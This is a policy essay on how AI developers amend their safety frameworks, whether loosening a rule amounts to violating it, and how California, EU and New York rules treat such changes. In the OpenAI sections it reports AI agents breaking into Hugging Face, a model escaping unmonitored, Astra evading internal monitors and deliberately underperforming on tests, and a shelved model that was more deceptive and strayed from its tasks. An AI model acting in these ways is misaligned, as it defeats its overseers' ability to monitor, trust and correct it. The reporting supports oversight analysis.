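Two facts count against the suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold to spare itself trouble. Staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 more than a year before it became hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold. The company had also already volunteered to do much of the work that crossing the lower level would have required.

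Anthropic did avoid having to announce that a model had crossed a line the company had drawn in advance. This matters because Holden Karnofsky admitted that he felt pressure not to reach such findings under the old policy. Anthropic could check whether the new definition changed any result by classifying Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and later models under both the old and new wording. If the results match for every model, the amendment only clarified the definition. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would need to explain why the old threshold was wrong for that particular model.

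The same test would be useful for biology. On May 26, 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It also refined its approach to publishing risk updates on individual models outside the regular schedule. Two weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use.

Anthropic did not say in its log whether the revised threshold was easier or harder to cross. On that entry alone, Zhu's coding rules would probably count the change as partially announced, because Anthropic named the threshold but not the direction of the change. The redline shows the new wording, but a reader needs some knowledge of biology to judge its effect.

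The innocent explanation is especially credible here. Developers use substitute tests for biology, so they need a definition that helps them choose the right ones. A definition that describes the wrong danger can make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic could support this explanation by describing the mismatch it found, such as a skill that the old threshold covered but does not help anyone build a new weapon. It would also have to say how Fable 5 compared with the old threshold.

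By May 2026, crossing a threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to pause in most situations, so it had less to gain from moving one than it would have had a year earlier. The May 2025 amendment therefore deserves more suspicion than the one in version 3.3, even though Anthropic made both shortly before a major release.

Employees are most likely to know why a company changed a threshold. In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its noncompliance policy, with more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about potential violations. But an amendment that the board has properly approved is not a violation of the policy, so an employee who thought the company made it for convenience might have no violation to report.

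### The text that governed Astra

OpenAI also rewrote its framework shortly before a threshold became relevant. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. By June, according to OpenAI, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

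In version 2, the company also expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. This would have been an amendment made just before a rule applied, but announced more than a year in advance. However, Astra arrived before the company made the amendment.

The events that led to the rewrite began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI announced on August 18, eleven days after it first warned that Astra might be Critical, that it would "evolve" the framework. In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current one and combined monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It released Astra on September 3, first to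 a limited set of organizations.

Version 2 governed that release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, refers to OpenAI's "current Preparedness Framework" and repeats version 2's definition of the Critical cyber threshold. "Path to Astra" links the framework's name to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of version 2.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and OpenAI must halt that development until it has specified a Critical standard. An appendix describes the High standard, but OpenAI left the Critical standard for later, so the rule took effect before OpenAI had worked out what it required.

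OpenAI gave its answer in blog posts and the system card. It isolated the environments in which models run code, encrypted saved copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also built a monitoring system that inspects the model's internal activity at every step. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

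These measures are stricter than OpenAI's earlier ones, and they follow the pattern that James Reason observed after industrial accidents. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

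But the framework did not change. As long as the Critical standard exists only in posts and a system card, OpenAI can loosen it without amending the framework, and comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the run, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they amounted to a Critical standard.

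OpenAI does not seem to have weakened the threshold itself. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this result to argue that Astra was only High. But its own experts found that Astra, without their guidance, took 41 hours to break into the official release of a widely used browser, and the company accepted the stricter classification.

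OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. Four outside companies tried to defeat them and found no attack serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI reported in the same system card that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, and could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as its main protection and the monitors as a second layer. Version 2 gives no figure for how reliable either must be.

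Because the published rules stayed the same, outsiders could at least accuse OpenAI of breaking them. Eleven days after the release, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The complaint probably concerns the company's compliance framework, since loss of control is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories.

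OpenAI does not appear to have replaced version 2 of the Preparedness Framework yet. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. It wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, ideally a "safety case", which is a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Version 2 contains no such condition, so adding one would make the written rules stricter. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not make clear whether this framework would be the promised rewrite or a separate document. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses version 2's three categories and its High and Critical levels.

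OpenAI's practice has therefore become stricter, but whether the rewritten framework will be stricter or weaker remains unknown. The company's explanation is credible, because the Hugging Face incident exposed a danger during testing that a framework centered on deployment handled poorly. When the new version appears, readers can check whether it turns the August controls into requirements, keeps the duty to halt, and would still classify Astra as Critical. If OpenAI raises the threshold above Astra and its successors, it will have removed its strictest requirements from the models that first triggered them.

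### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It told the public that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

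In this case, OpenAI kept a standard that stood in the way of a release. The standard appears to have been an internal one for alignment, not one of the capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could have lowered it without amending any published text, and outsiders would have been unlikely to notice.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra deserves the same scrutiny as the amendments, because holding a model back can also be convenient. After the Hugging Face incident, another misbehaving model would have been very damaging for OpenAI. Shelving the model also caused little delay. The company published the safety documentation for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and for GPT-6.2 about seven weeks after the news about Astra. A developer that expects to have a better model soon gives up less by shelving the current one. But OpenAI wrote in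 *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that holding the model back had a real downside for the company.

The pass marks for the two models would help show whether OpenAI kept its standard. If OpenAI set them before testing and GPT-6.2 met the same marks that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, OpenAI kept the standard until a model met it. If OpenAI lowered the marks between the two tests, it only postponed the amendment.

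## Whether loosening a rule amounts to violating it

A developer that loosens a requirement before it applies has not violated the current text of its framework. Whether the change still amounts to a violation is an old question. Lawyers have asked it about government agencies that write rules for themselves, and philosophers have asked it about promises people make to themselves.

### Why amending a rule may not be violating it

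A rule applies only while it is in force. If the authorities raise a speed limit from 50 to 60, a driver who then travels at 60 has not broken the old limit. The case of an AI developer is less simple because the developer both sets the rules and has to follow them. American law has a doctrine for government agencies in that position.

The doctrine takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who had entered the United States without a visa in 1932, asked the government in 1948 to suspend his deportation. Congress had given the Attorney General the power to grant such requests. The Attorney General had delegated that power by regulation to a Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could remove. Accardi alleged that before the board turned him down, the Attorney General circulated a confidential list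 of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that Accardi should get a new hearing if he could prove this. The Attorney General's regulations told the board to use its own judgment, and "as long as the regulations remain operative" he could not dictate its decisions. The dissenters replied that the Attorney General had created the board and that its decisions were legally his, so he could hardly wrong anyone by influencing it.

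Government lawyers apply the doctrine quite literally, as the Department of Justice's *Agency Rules as Constraints on the Exercise of an Agency's Statutory Discretion* (1983) shows. Congress had just allowed the housing department to insure some mortgages up to 140% above a set amount, but the department's own rule still set the limit at 90%. The lawyers concluded that the housing department had to amend its rule before it could insure a larger mortgage, even though Congress had already approved the higher limit and skipping the step would harm few people, if any.

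A developer that wants to do something its framework prohibits therefore complies only if it amends the framework first. Most amendments by AI developers have met this condition. A small exception is Anthropic's use of test tasks other than those named in its first policy. If the policy is read as requiring an amendment first, this was a violation, and changing the text afterward did not undo it.

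*Nader v. Bork* (1973), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned a much more serious case. A Justice Department regulation protected Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, from removal except for "extraordinary improprieties". On October 20, 1973, Acting Attorney General Robert Bork dismissed Cox on President Nixon's orders without alleging any. Three days later Bork revoked the regulation and backdated the change to October 21. Within three weeks the department had adopted an almost identical regulation for Cox's successor.

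The judge ruled that the dismissal was illegal because the regulation was in force that day. He also refused to recognize the revocation, which he called "simply a ruse" to remove Cox while keeping the office. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but this one suggests that a formally correct amendment can fail if its only purpose is to permit one forbidden act. An agency's freedom to revoke such protections is still disputed. Lawfare's *Can the Special Counsel Regulations Be Unilaterally Revoked?* challenges the view that the executive branch can revoke them whenever it likes, because a court might review the revocation.

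The Accardi doctrine supports the view that loosening a rule does not violate it, but the doctrine assumes limits on amendment that mostly don't apply to AI developers. Agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and invite comments, and the Department of Justice lawyers warned that courts often reject administrative convenience as an excuse for skipping these steps. A developer's board can approve a change that outsiders first see on the day it takes effect.

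The doctrine also applies only to rules that create duties. In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*, a federal appeals court held that fair play requires an agency to follow even its informal rules when they affect other people's interests. But the Justice Department's lawyers distinguished such rules from policy statements that only express a wish. Many sentences in safety frameworks are closer to those policy statements. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause has not promised one, so it would not violate a commitment by continuing.

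Mastrodimos (2023), in a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, asks why agencies set themselves deadlines when citizens can sue them for missing one. One explanation is that a deadline helps current officials entrench their preferences against their successors. Another is that it makes the agency's plans credible, so companies comply without waiting to be forced. Anthropic similarly hoped in 2023 that its policy would spur its own staff and encourage competitors to follow. But an agency's deadline is credible partly because a court can enforce it until the agency changes it, while the credibility of a developer's commitment depends mostly on how much an amendment would embarrass the company.

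Open amendment also lets developers improve their rules. Stelling and colleagues accept that some frameworks may change because a developer discovered that its original commitment was poorly calibrated. A company that could not correct a bad rule would have to follow it or break it, which was the choice facing the workers on Piper Alpha. This is a good reason to let developers amend their frameworks, but it does not show that any particular amendment was justified.

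Finally, defenders of amendment can argue that a company deceives nobody if it discloses the change. This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, but not of its October 2024 revision, in which Anthropic removed its general promise to pause while telling readers that it was maintaining its commitment. Poor disclosure can also mislead auditors. As Zhu points out, an auditor who compares a developer's conduct only with the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline.

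Even full disclosure only helps people with decisions they have not yet made. Someone who joined a company in 2024 because of a promise has already worked there for two years when the company announces in 2026 that it is withdrawing that promise.

### Why a rule that its author can cancel may never have been binding

Thomas Hobbes reached the opposite conclusion in 1651, when he argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes thought that someone who can be free whenever he wants is free already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes him as writing that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound."

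The modern version comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer, who argued in the late 1950s that nobody can have duties to himself. His argument has three premises:

- If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against the first.
- Anyone who has a right can give it up and release the other person from the duty.
- Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If I owed something to myself, then by the first premise I would have a right against myself, and by the second I could release myself. The third premise rules that out. Singer concluded that a promise to oneself is really a resolution rather than a promise, a way of saying that one is determined to do something.

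On this view, a safety framework is also just a resolution. It describes what the company currently intends to do, and the company can later change those intentions. Mowshowitz quotes a similar objection by Oliver Habryka to Anthropic's search for better commitments: "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments."

The argument applies to the company as a whole, not to every person in it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted that nobody is bound by commitments to himself, but he still thought citizens had duties to the sovereign people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* explains that each citizen is only a part of the sovereign and so cannot cancel the duty alone. In the same way, an engineer at Anthropic has to follow the policy because she cannot amend it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and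 the board can amend it together.

Several philosophers reject Hobbes's step from "can be free" to "is free". G. A. Cohen argued that a lawmaker whose own law applies to him has to obey it until he repeals it. Connie Rosati compared this with a promise. If you promise to help a friend move house, she could release you at any moment, but you still have to help her unless she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these as replies to the paradox. The majority in Accardi reasoned in much the same way, while the dissenters' view was closer to Hobbes's.

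The replies establish that a self-made rule can exist, but not that it constrains anyone. Paul Schofield objects that being under a duty partly means being unable to escape it just by deciding to. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that people can release themselves from such duties, but he accepts that rights against oneself are peculiar, because choosing to do what such a right forbids usually waives it. He compares these rights to an imaginary glass that is fragile but never breaks, because it turns to stone whenever something is about to hit it.

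A developer that amended its framework whenever a requirement was about to apply would never violate its own rules, so outsiders could learn nothing from its perfect compliance record.

In practice, amending a framework is usually harder than changing one's mind. Anthropic requires a board vote and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and its staff discussed something like version 3.0 for more than a year before it took effect. This process gives opponents inside the company time to object. Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025 without changing the version number, which looks much closer to a change of mind, although outsiders cannot tell how much discussion came first.

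Philosophers who accept self-release have also tried to say when it is valid. In Yuliya Kanygina's example, Linda, who has diabetes and craves cake, tells herself that a slice or two will do no harm, although she knows the risks. Kanygina thinks Linda has not released herself from her duty to look after her health, because she decided out of weakness and negligence. Thomas Hill, by contrast, sees no problem with reconsidering a promise because of new information that the promiser did not anticipate. Janis Schaab describes a man who promises himself to save money before buying a laptop, then learns that he is getting a raise and can afford it now.

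A developer's amendment is more like the raise if the company learned something that removed the point of the rule, and more like the cake if the company already knew the arguments for the rule and gave them up when the rule became inconvenient.

### The promise to everyone else

The comparison with promises to oneself may also be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty *about* oneself from a duty *to* oneself, using the example of a person who promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The promise is only about what the person wears, but he owes it to the friend, and only the friend can release him. A safety framework is likewise about the developer's own conduct, but the developer publishes it, and Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment". If a framework is a promise to the public, the developer's board cannot cancel it by voting, because the public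 has not released the company.

A person can also make a promise to a group that includes herself. Allen Habib imagines a sales manager who promises $100 to whoever on her team, herself included, sells the most next week. She might be able to excuse herself from paying if she wins, but not if a colleague does. An AI developer can likewise waive its own interest in its safeguards, but it cannot waive everyone else's.

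The public is hard to treat as the recipient of a promise, because it is a vaguely defined group and most people have never heard of safety frameworks or accepted any promise. But some recipients are easy to identify. Sixteen companies made pledges at the Seoul summit, Anthropic described its policy in a response to the British government, and employees told job candidates and critics what the policy meant. The recipients of these statements have a much stronger claim to have been promised something than someone who first read the framework after it changed.

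A more serious objection is that the developer reserved the right to change the policy. If it promised to follow the policy only until it changed it, a change does not break the promise. This is a fair reading of the words, but it lets the developer cancel the promise for any reason, so the promise gives others no more assurance than a statement of intent. People who heard the word "commitment" could reasonably think that the power to amend had some limit, especially since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental.

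A court might still not enforce such a promise. In the Watergate case, the Attorney General had given the Senate detailed assurances of Cox's independence before being confirmed himself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that these assurances had no legal effect, whatever their moral or political importance. Contract and consumer law have their own tests for promises that one side can change.

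A developer could never get everyone who relied on its framework to release it from its commitments. Telling them about a proposed change early enough for them to object is probably the nearest practical equivalent.

### When changing rules stop guiding anyone

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked what rules must be like to guide people's conduct. He told the story of a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. Rex keeps some rules secret, applies others retroactively, and changes them so often that his subjects cannot adjust their behavior. Fuller concluded that a complete failure in any of the eight ways produces no legal system at all, not merely a bad one.

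Fuller's test fits safety frameworks only loosely, because Rex, the king in his example, made rules for other people, while a company writes a framework for itself. But employees have to plan their work around the framework, and outsiders use it to predict what the company will do.

Changes can come too often for either group. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 by September. Most of these revisions were small, so staff could probably keep up, but someone preparing tests for a threshold in March might have had to check the wording again in April and May. Secrecy is a more common problem, because developers omit many changes from their summaries of revisions. Most of these changes were not secret in Rex's sense, since the old and new texts were usually public, but they had much the same effect on a reader who relied on the company's summary.

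Retroactive changes are rarer. Bork's backdated order is a clear case. A developer would do something similar if it released a model in breach of its framework and then judged the release by a later version.

Fuller also listed laws that demand the impossible among Rex's failures. This helps Anthropic, because if no company can protect its models from the most capable state hackers, a rule requiring one company to do so gives its security team little guidance. But Anthropic could have followed its old rule, which required safeguards *or* a pause, since a company can always stop. A better argument for Anthropic is that nobody inside the company would have followed a rule that might have stopped its work for years. Fuller counted a gap between the written rule and what officials do as another failure, and a company can close that gap by either amending the rule or obeying it.

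### Departures that survive an amendment

James Reason defines a violation as a deliberate departure from practices considered necessary for safety, whether or not the written rules require them. A developer's amendment to its framework is therefore only indirect evidence of a violation.

Differences between a developer's public framework and its practice sometimes count in the developer's favor. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document. OpenAI dropped its promise of external access in April 2025, but outside companies still tested the safeguards of at least one model, Astra, in 2026.

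In other cases, loosening a rule does meet the definition, because deleting a requirement does not make the practice unnecessary. Regulators and designers help decide which practices are necessary in most hazardous industries, but in AI, the developer's own safety recommendations are often the best available evidence of what it considers necessary.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is the clearest example. The company no longer requires itself to meet certain levels of safety, but it still recommends them to the industry as adequate for managing the risk. It seems to have changed its own duties without changing its view of what safety requires. If it builds a model covered by these recommendations and does not meet them, it knowingly departs from a practice it considers necessary. Anthropic almost acknowledges this, since it says its risk reports will address any gaps between its actual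 measures and its recommendations.

The best reply is that a measure that is necessary if everyone adopts it can be pointless if only one company does. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and a thief needs to steal only one. Perfect security at one developer still leaves the thief four easy targets if the others have weak security, while perfect security at all five leaves none. Someone could therefore sincerely recommend the measure to all five and see little reason for one to adopt it alone.

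Like the argument for competitor clauses, this reply works less well when each model is dangerous by itself. Suppose instead that each of the five models has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 5%, and a developer that makes its own model safe reduces it to about 4%, whatever the others do.

Anthropic's own argument is slightly different. It says that it may be unable to reach the highest levels alone and would fall behind if it paused. These are reasons to depart from a practice that remains necessary, and they could be good ones. The divers on Piper Alpha, for example, were right to ignore the emergency procedure. If an amendment is equivalent to a violation, the developer owes people the same explanation it would have owed them for breaking the rule, but it may still have made the right choice.

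### Four questions to ask about an amendment

These arguments suggest four questions:

- *Was the old rule about to apply?* If so, the developer may have been avoiding a particular result, as Bork did, or giving in to temptation, as Linda did.
- *Did the reason concern the risk or the cost of complying?* New evidence about the danger can remove the point of a rule. The discovery that the rule is expensive usually cannot. A useful check is whether someone who cared only about safety, and not about the company's money or market position, would have wanted the change.
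- *Had others relied on the rule?* If they had, the developer was not merely revising a resolution of its own.
- *Could they see and contest the change beforehand?* Early notice gives people who relied on a rule some of the control that they would have over an ordinary promise.

Whether an amendment amounts to a violation depends mostly on the reason for the change and other people's reliance on the rule, not on the number of bad answers. Timing is mainly evidence about the reason, and advance notice can reduce the wrong done to people who relied on the rule. The table applies the questions to five amendments.

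| Amendment | About to apply? | Risk or cost? | Had others relied on it? | Could they contest it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft discusses improvements every 12 months instead of every six (February 2026) | yes, regularly | mainly convenience | probably not | no | ordinary revision |
| Anthropic tests models every six months instead of every three (October 2024) | yes, after a missed deadline | stated reason concerns the quality of tests | little evidence | no | ordinary revision, if the tests improved |
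| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | yes, eight days later | no reason in the public log | little evidence | no | undecidable |
| xAI removes its numerical limit on dishonesty (June 2026) | yes, at each deployment | no reason given | little evidence | no | undecidable |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause (February 2026) | not yet | both | yes, some people | not the public | equivalent to violation |

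Microsoft made its change for convenience and without warning, which counts against it, but the change is still ordinary. It is hard to imagine anyone planning around how often these discussions happen, and holding them once a year does not make a model noticeably more dangerous.

Anthropic's longer test interval is harder to judge. The change saved the company work, but someone who cared only about safety might also prefer two careful rounds of tests a year to four hurried ones.

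The verdict on the commitment to pause is the most debatable. The timing favors Anthropic, and its reasons are partly about risk. A reader convinced that pausing alone would make the world less safe could call the amendment a drastic but ordinary revision.

There are two reasons to judge the revision more severely. First, Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, when it refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own, so competition was not the kind of new information Hill had in mind. Anthropic did learn later that governments were slow and the thresholds ambiguous, but a commitment to pause unilaterally matters most when nobody else is willing to help. Second, employees had presented the policy as something that would hold the company to its word under pressure. For people who believed them, it made little difference whether Anthropic broke the rule or removed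 it because it did not intend to keep it. Mowshowitz described the revision as Anthropic announcing that it intended to violate the old policy.

Anthropic did the equivalent of breaking a promise when it loosened its rule. The company would also commit a violation in James Reason's sense if it built a model without safeguards that it still considered necessary even for a developer acting alone.

Anthropic handled disclosure worse in an earlier change, when it removed its general promise to pause in October 2024. People who relied on the promise were not told about the change, so they could not contest it. The removal was equivalent to violating the promise, even though there is no evidence that it made any model less safe at the time.

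Anthropic and xAI hold the evidence that is missing for the two undecidable amendments. Anthropic would have to say whether its controls already met the old security standard in May 2025. xAI might only have to disclose the highest score on the dishonesty test among the models it has deployed since June 2026. If that score is above one in two, xAI deployed a model that its previous framework would have stopped, and if it is below, the company did not need the amendment to release any of them.

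## What current law requires when a framework is changed

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to give a reason for any material change. The European Union places similar duties on companies that sign its code of practice, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These rules make breaking a framework riskier but leave developers largely free to weaken it.

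### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The California Governor's Office presented it as "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. A company that breaks its framework therefore also breaks the law.

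SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

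Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Zhu points out that the law does not define "material". It also does not require the developer to list the changes, state whether each one loosens or tightens a commitment, or keep the old version online.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

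Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with these duties, one penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be higher, because the law does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or several.

### Breaking a rule on Monday or changing it on Sunday

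Suppose a developer's framework requires outside experts to test every model above a certain threshold before release. If the developer releases such a model without the tests, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

Now suppose the board deletes the requirement on Sunday. Monday's release complies with the framework in force that day. The company still has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but by then the model may have been in use for four weeks. The company risks a penalty only if it misses that deadline or misleads people about the change.

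Something close to this sequence happened in June 2026. On June 8, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its compliance framework, the document it presents as meeting the law. It released Claude Fable 5 the next day. The changelog, which Zhu reproduces, gives a one-sentence reason: the new threshold would better track the danger. Anthropic had given the same reason for changing its voluntary policy on May 26. This probably satisfies SB 53's requirement for a justification, since the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

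The June revision may only have made the two documents consistent, so it does not prove that Fable 5 would have breached the old threshold. But outsiders can't tell from the changelog whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross, and Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier version. They can compare the old and new wording of the voluntary policy, but not of the text the state is most likely to enforce.

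SB 53 places some limits on a Sunday amendment. A developer must describe in its framework how it revisits and updates the text, and it must comply with what it has written. If the framework requires a board vote, a change made by the chief executive alone would be a violation. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Accardi, where the Attorney General had to respect the independence of the Board of Immigration Appeals until he changed the regulation granting it. Nothing obliges a developer to write a procedure that restricts changes, but it could even promise 60 days' public notice of any change. That promise would bind the developer until it changed the notice rule itself, which would also take 60 days' notice.

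The ban on misleading statements also covers the reasons a company gives for a change. If a company claimed that new evidence had made a safeguard unnecessary, when the real reason was that it had run out of time, it might be liable for misrepresenting how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban could also apply to a misleading changelog. In October 2024, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause and told readers it was "maintaining" its commitment. If SB 53 had been in force then, the state could have asked whether that statement was materially misleading. A company that openly admits it is dropping a rule because of the cost faces much less legal risk.

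A court might also disregard an amendment whose only purpose was to permit one release, as the judge did when he called Robert Bork's revocation of the special prosecutor's protections a ruse. To support this argument, California could cite SB 53's requirement that developers update their frameworks "as appropriate", but the support would be weak because the phrase most naturally means "when needed".

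Employees have some protection if they object to an amendment. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the authorities. The protection also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no violation has occurred. This second ground could cover an engineer who thinks a new threshold is dangerous, but not one who merely thinks the company changed it for convenience.

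### What a developer cannot remove

SB 53 lists ten topics that every framework must cover. They include:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the response to safety incidents
- risks from using models inside the company

The law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each required topic, but it doesn't set how strict the rules on those topics must be. A developer that deleted its whole section on outside assessors would no longer have a compliant framework. If it instead replaced "outside experts will test every model above the threshold" with "we decide case by case whether to use outside experts", it would still have described its approach.

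An earlier draft of the law would have required developers to get annual outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. Audits would have made violations easier to detect, but they would not have stopped a developer from weakening a rule.

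The legislature also found that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding imposes no duty, so the state cannot penalize a developer for adopting a framework too weak for the danger.

### Europe's code and New York's law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Zhu's summary, the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to maintain a framework and assess it at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the company must give the update to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, within five business days.

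These duties are stricter than California's because the regulator learns of a change sooner and the developer has to explain what changed as well as why. But the public may learn less, because the code generally asks companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when this helps to manage the risk. The AI Office will have the old and new texts, so it could measure silent changes by every signatory without new legal power, as Zhu notes.

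Unlike SB 53, the AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk, and this duty remains whatever a company deletes from its framework. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They define the criteria themselves, so a company could still move its thresholds, but the Commission could object that the weaker version no longer satisfies the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

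Legal minimums can also give companies a reason to lower their own standards. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it halved how often it discusses possible improvements, and both California and the EU code require a review only once a year. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase close to the code's wording. Both changes brought the company closer to the rules' schedule or language but loosened its commitment.

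New York's RAISE Act takes most of its rules on frameworks from SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer could not have avoided that ban by amending its own policy. The governor and legislature agreed to drop the ban. The amended law still has other provisions stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

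| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Must a developer follow its framework? | May it weaken the framework? | What must it disclose about a change? | Who can punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | yes | yes | yes, if the text still covers the ten topics | the new text and a justification, publicly, within 30 days | the state Attorney General |
| EU code of practice | yes, for signatories | yes | only if it still meets the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk | the new text and a changelog, to the AI Office, within five business days | the European Commission, under the AI Act |
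| New York's RAISE Act | no, from January 1, 2027 | yes | yes, on similar terms to California | largely as in California | the state Attorney General |
| Seoul pledge (2024) | not a law | yes, by its own promise | the pledge to stop at intolerable risk remains | progress, publicly | nobody |

### The pledge that no company can amend alone

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge contains no exception for a developer whose competitors continue developing or deploying their own models.

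Four of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey contained no conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised to halt it in the extreme case.

Meta's later change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is compatible with the pledge, since Meta must still reduce the risk before deployment. Anthropic's version 3.0 is much harder to reconcile with it, because the company has no duty to stop if a careless competitor is close behind.

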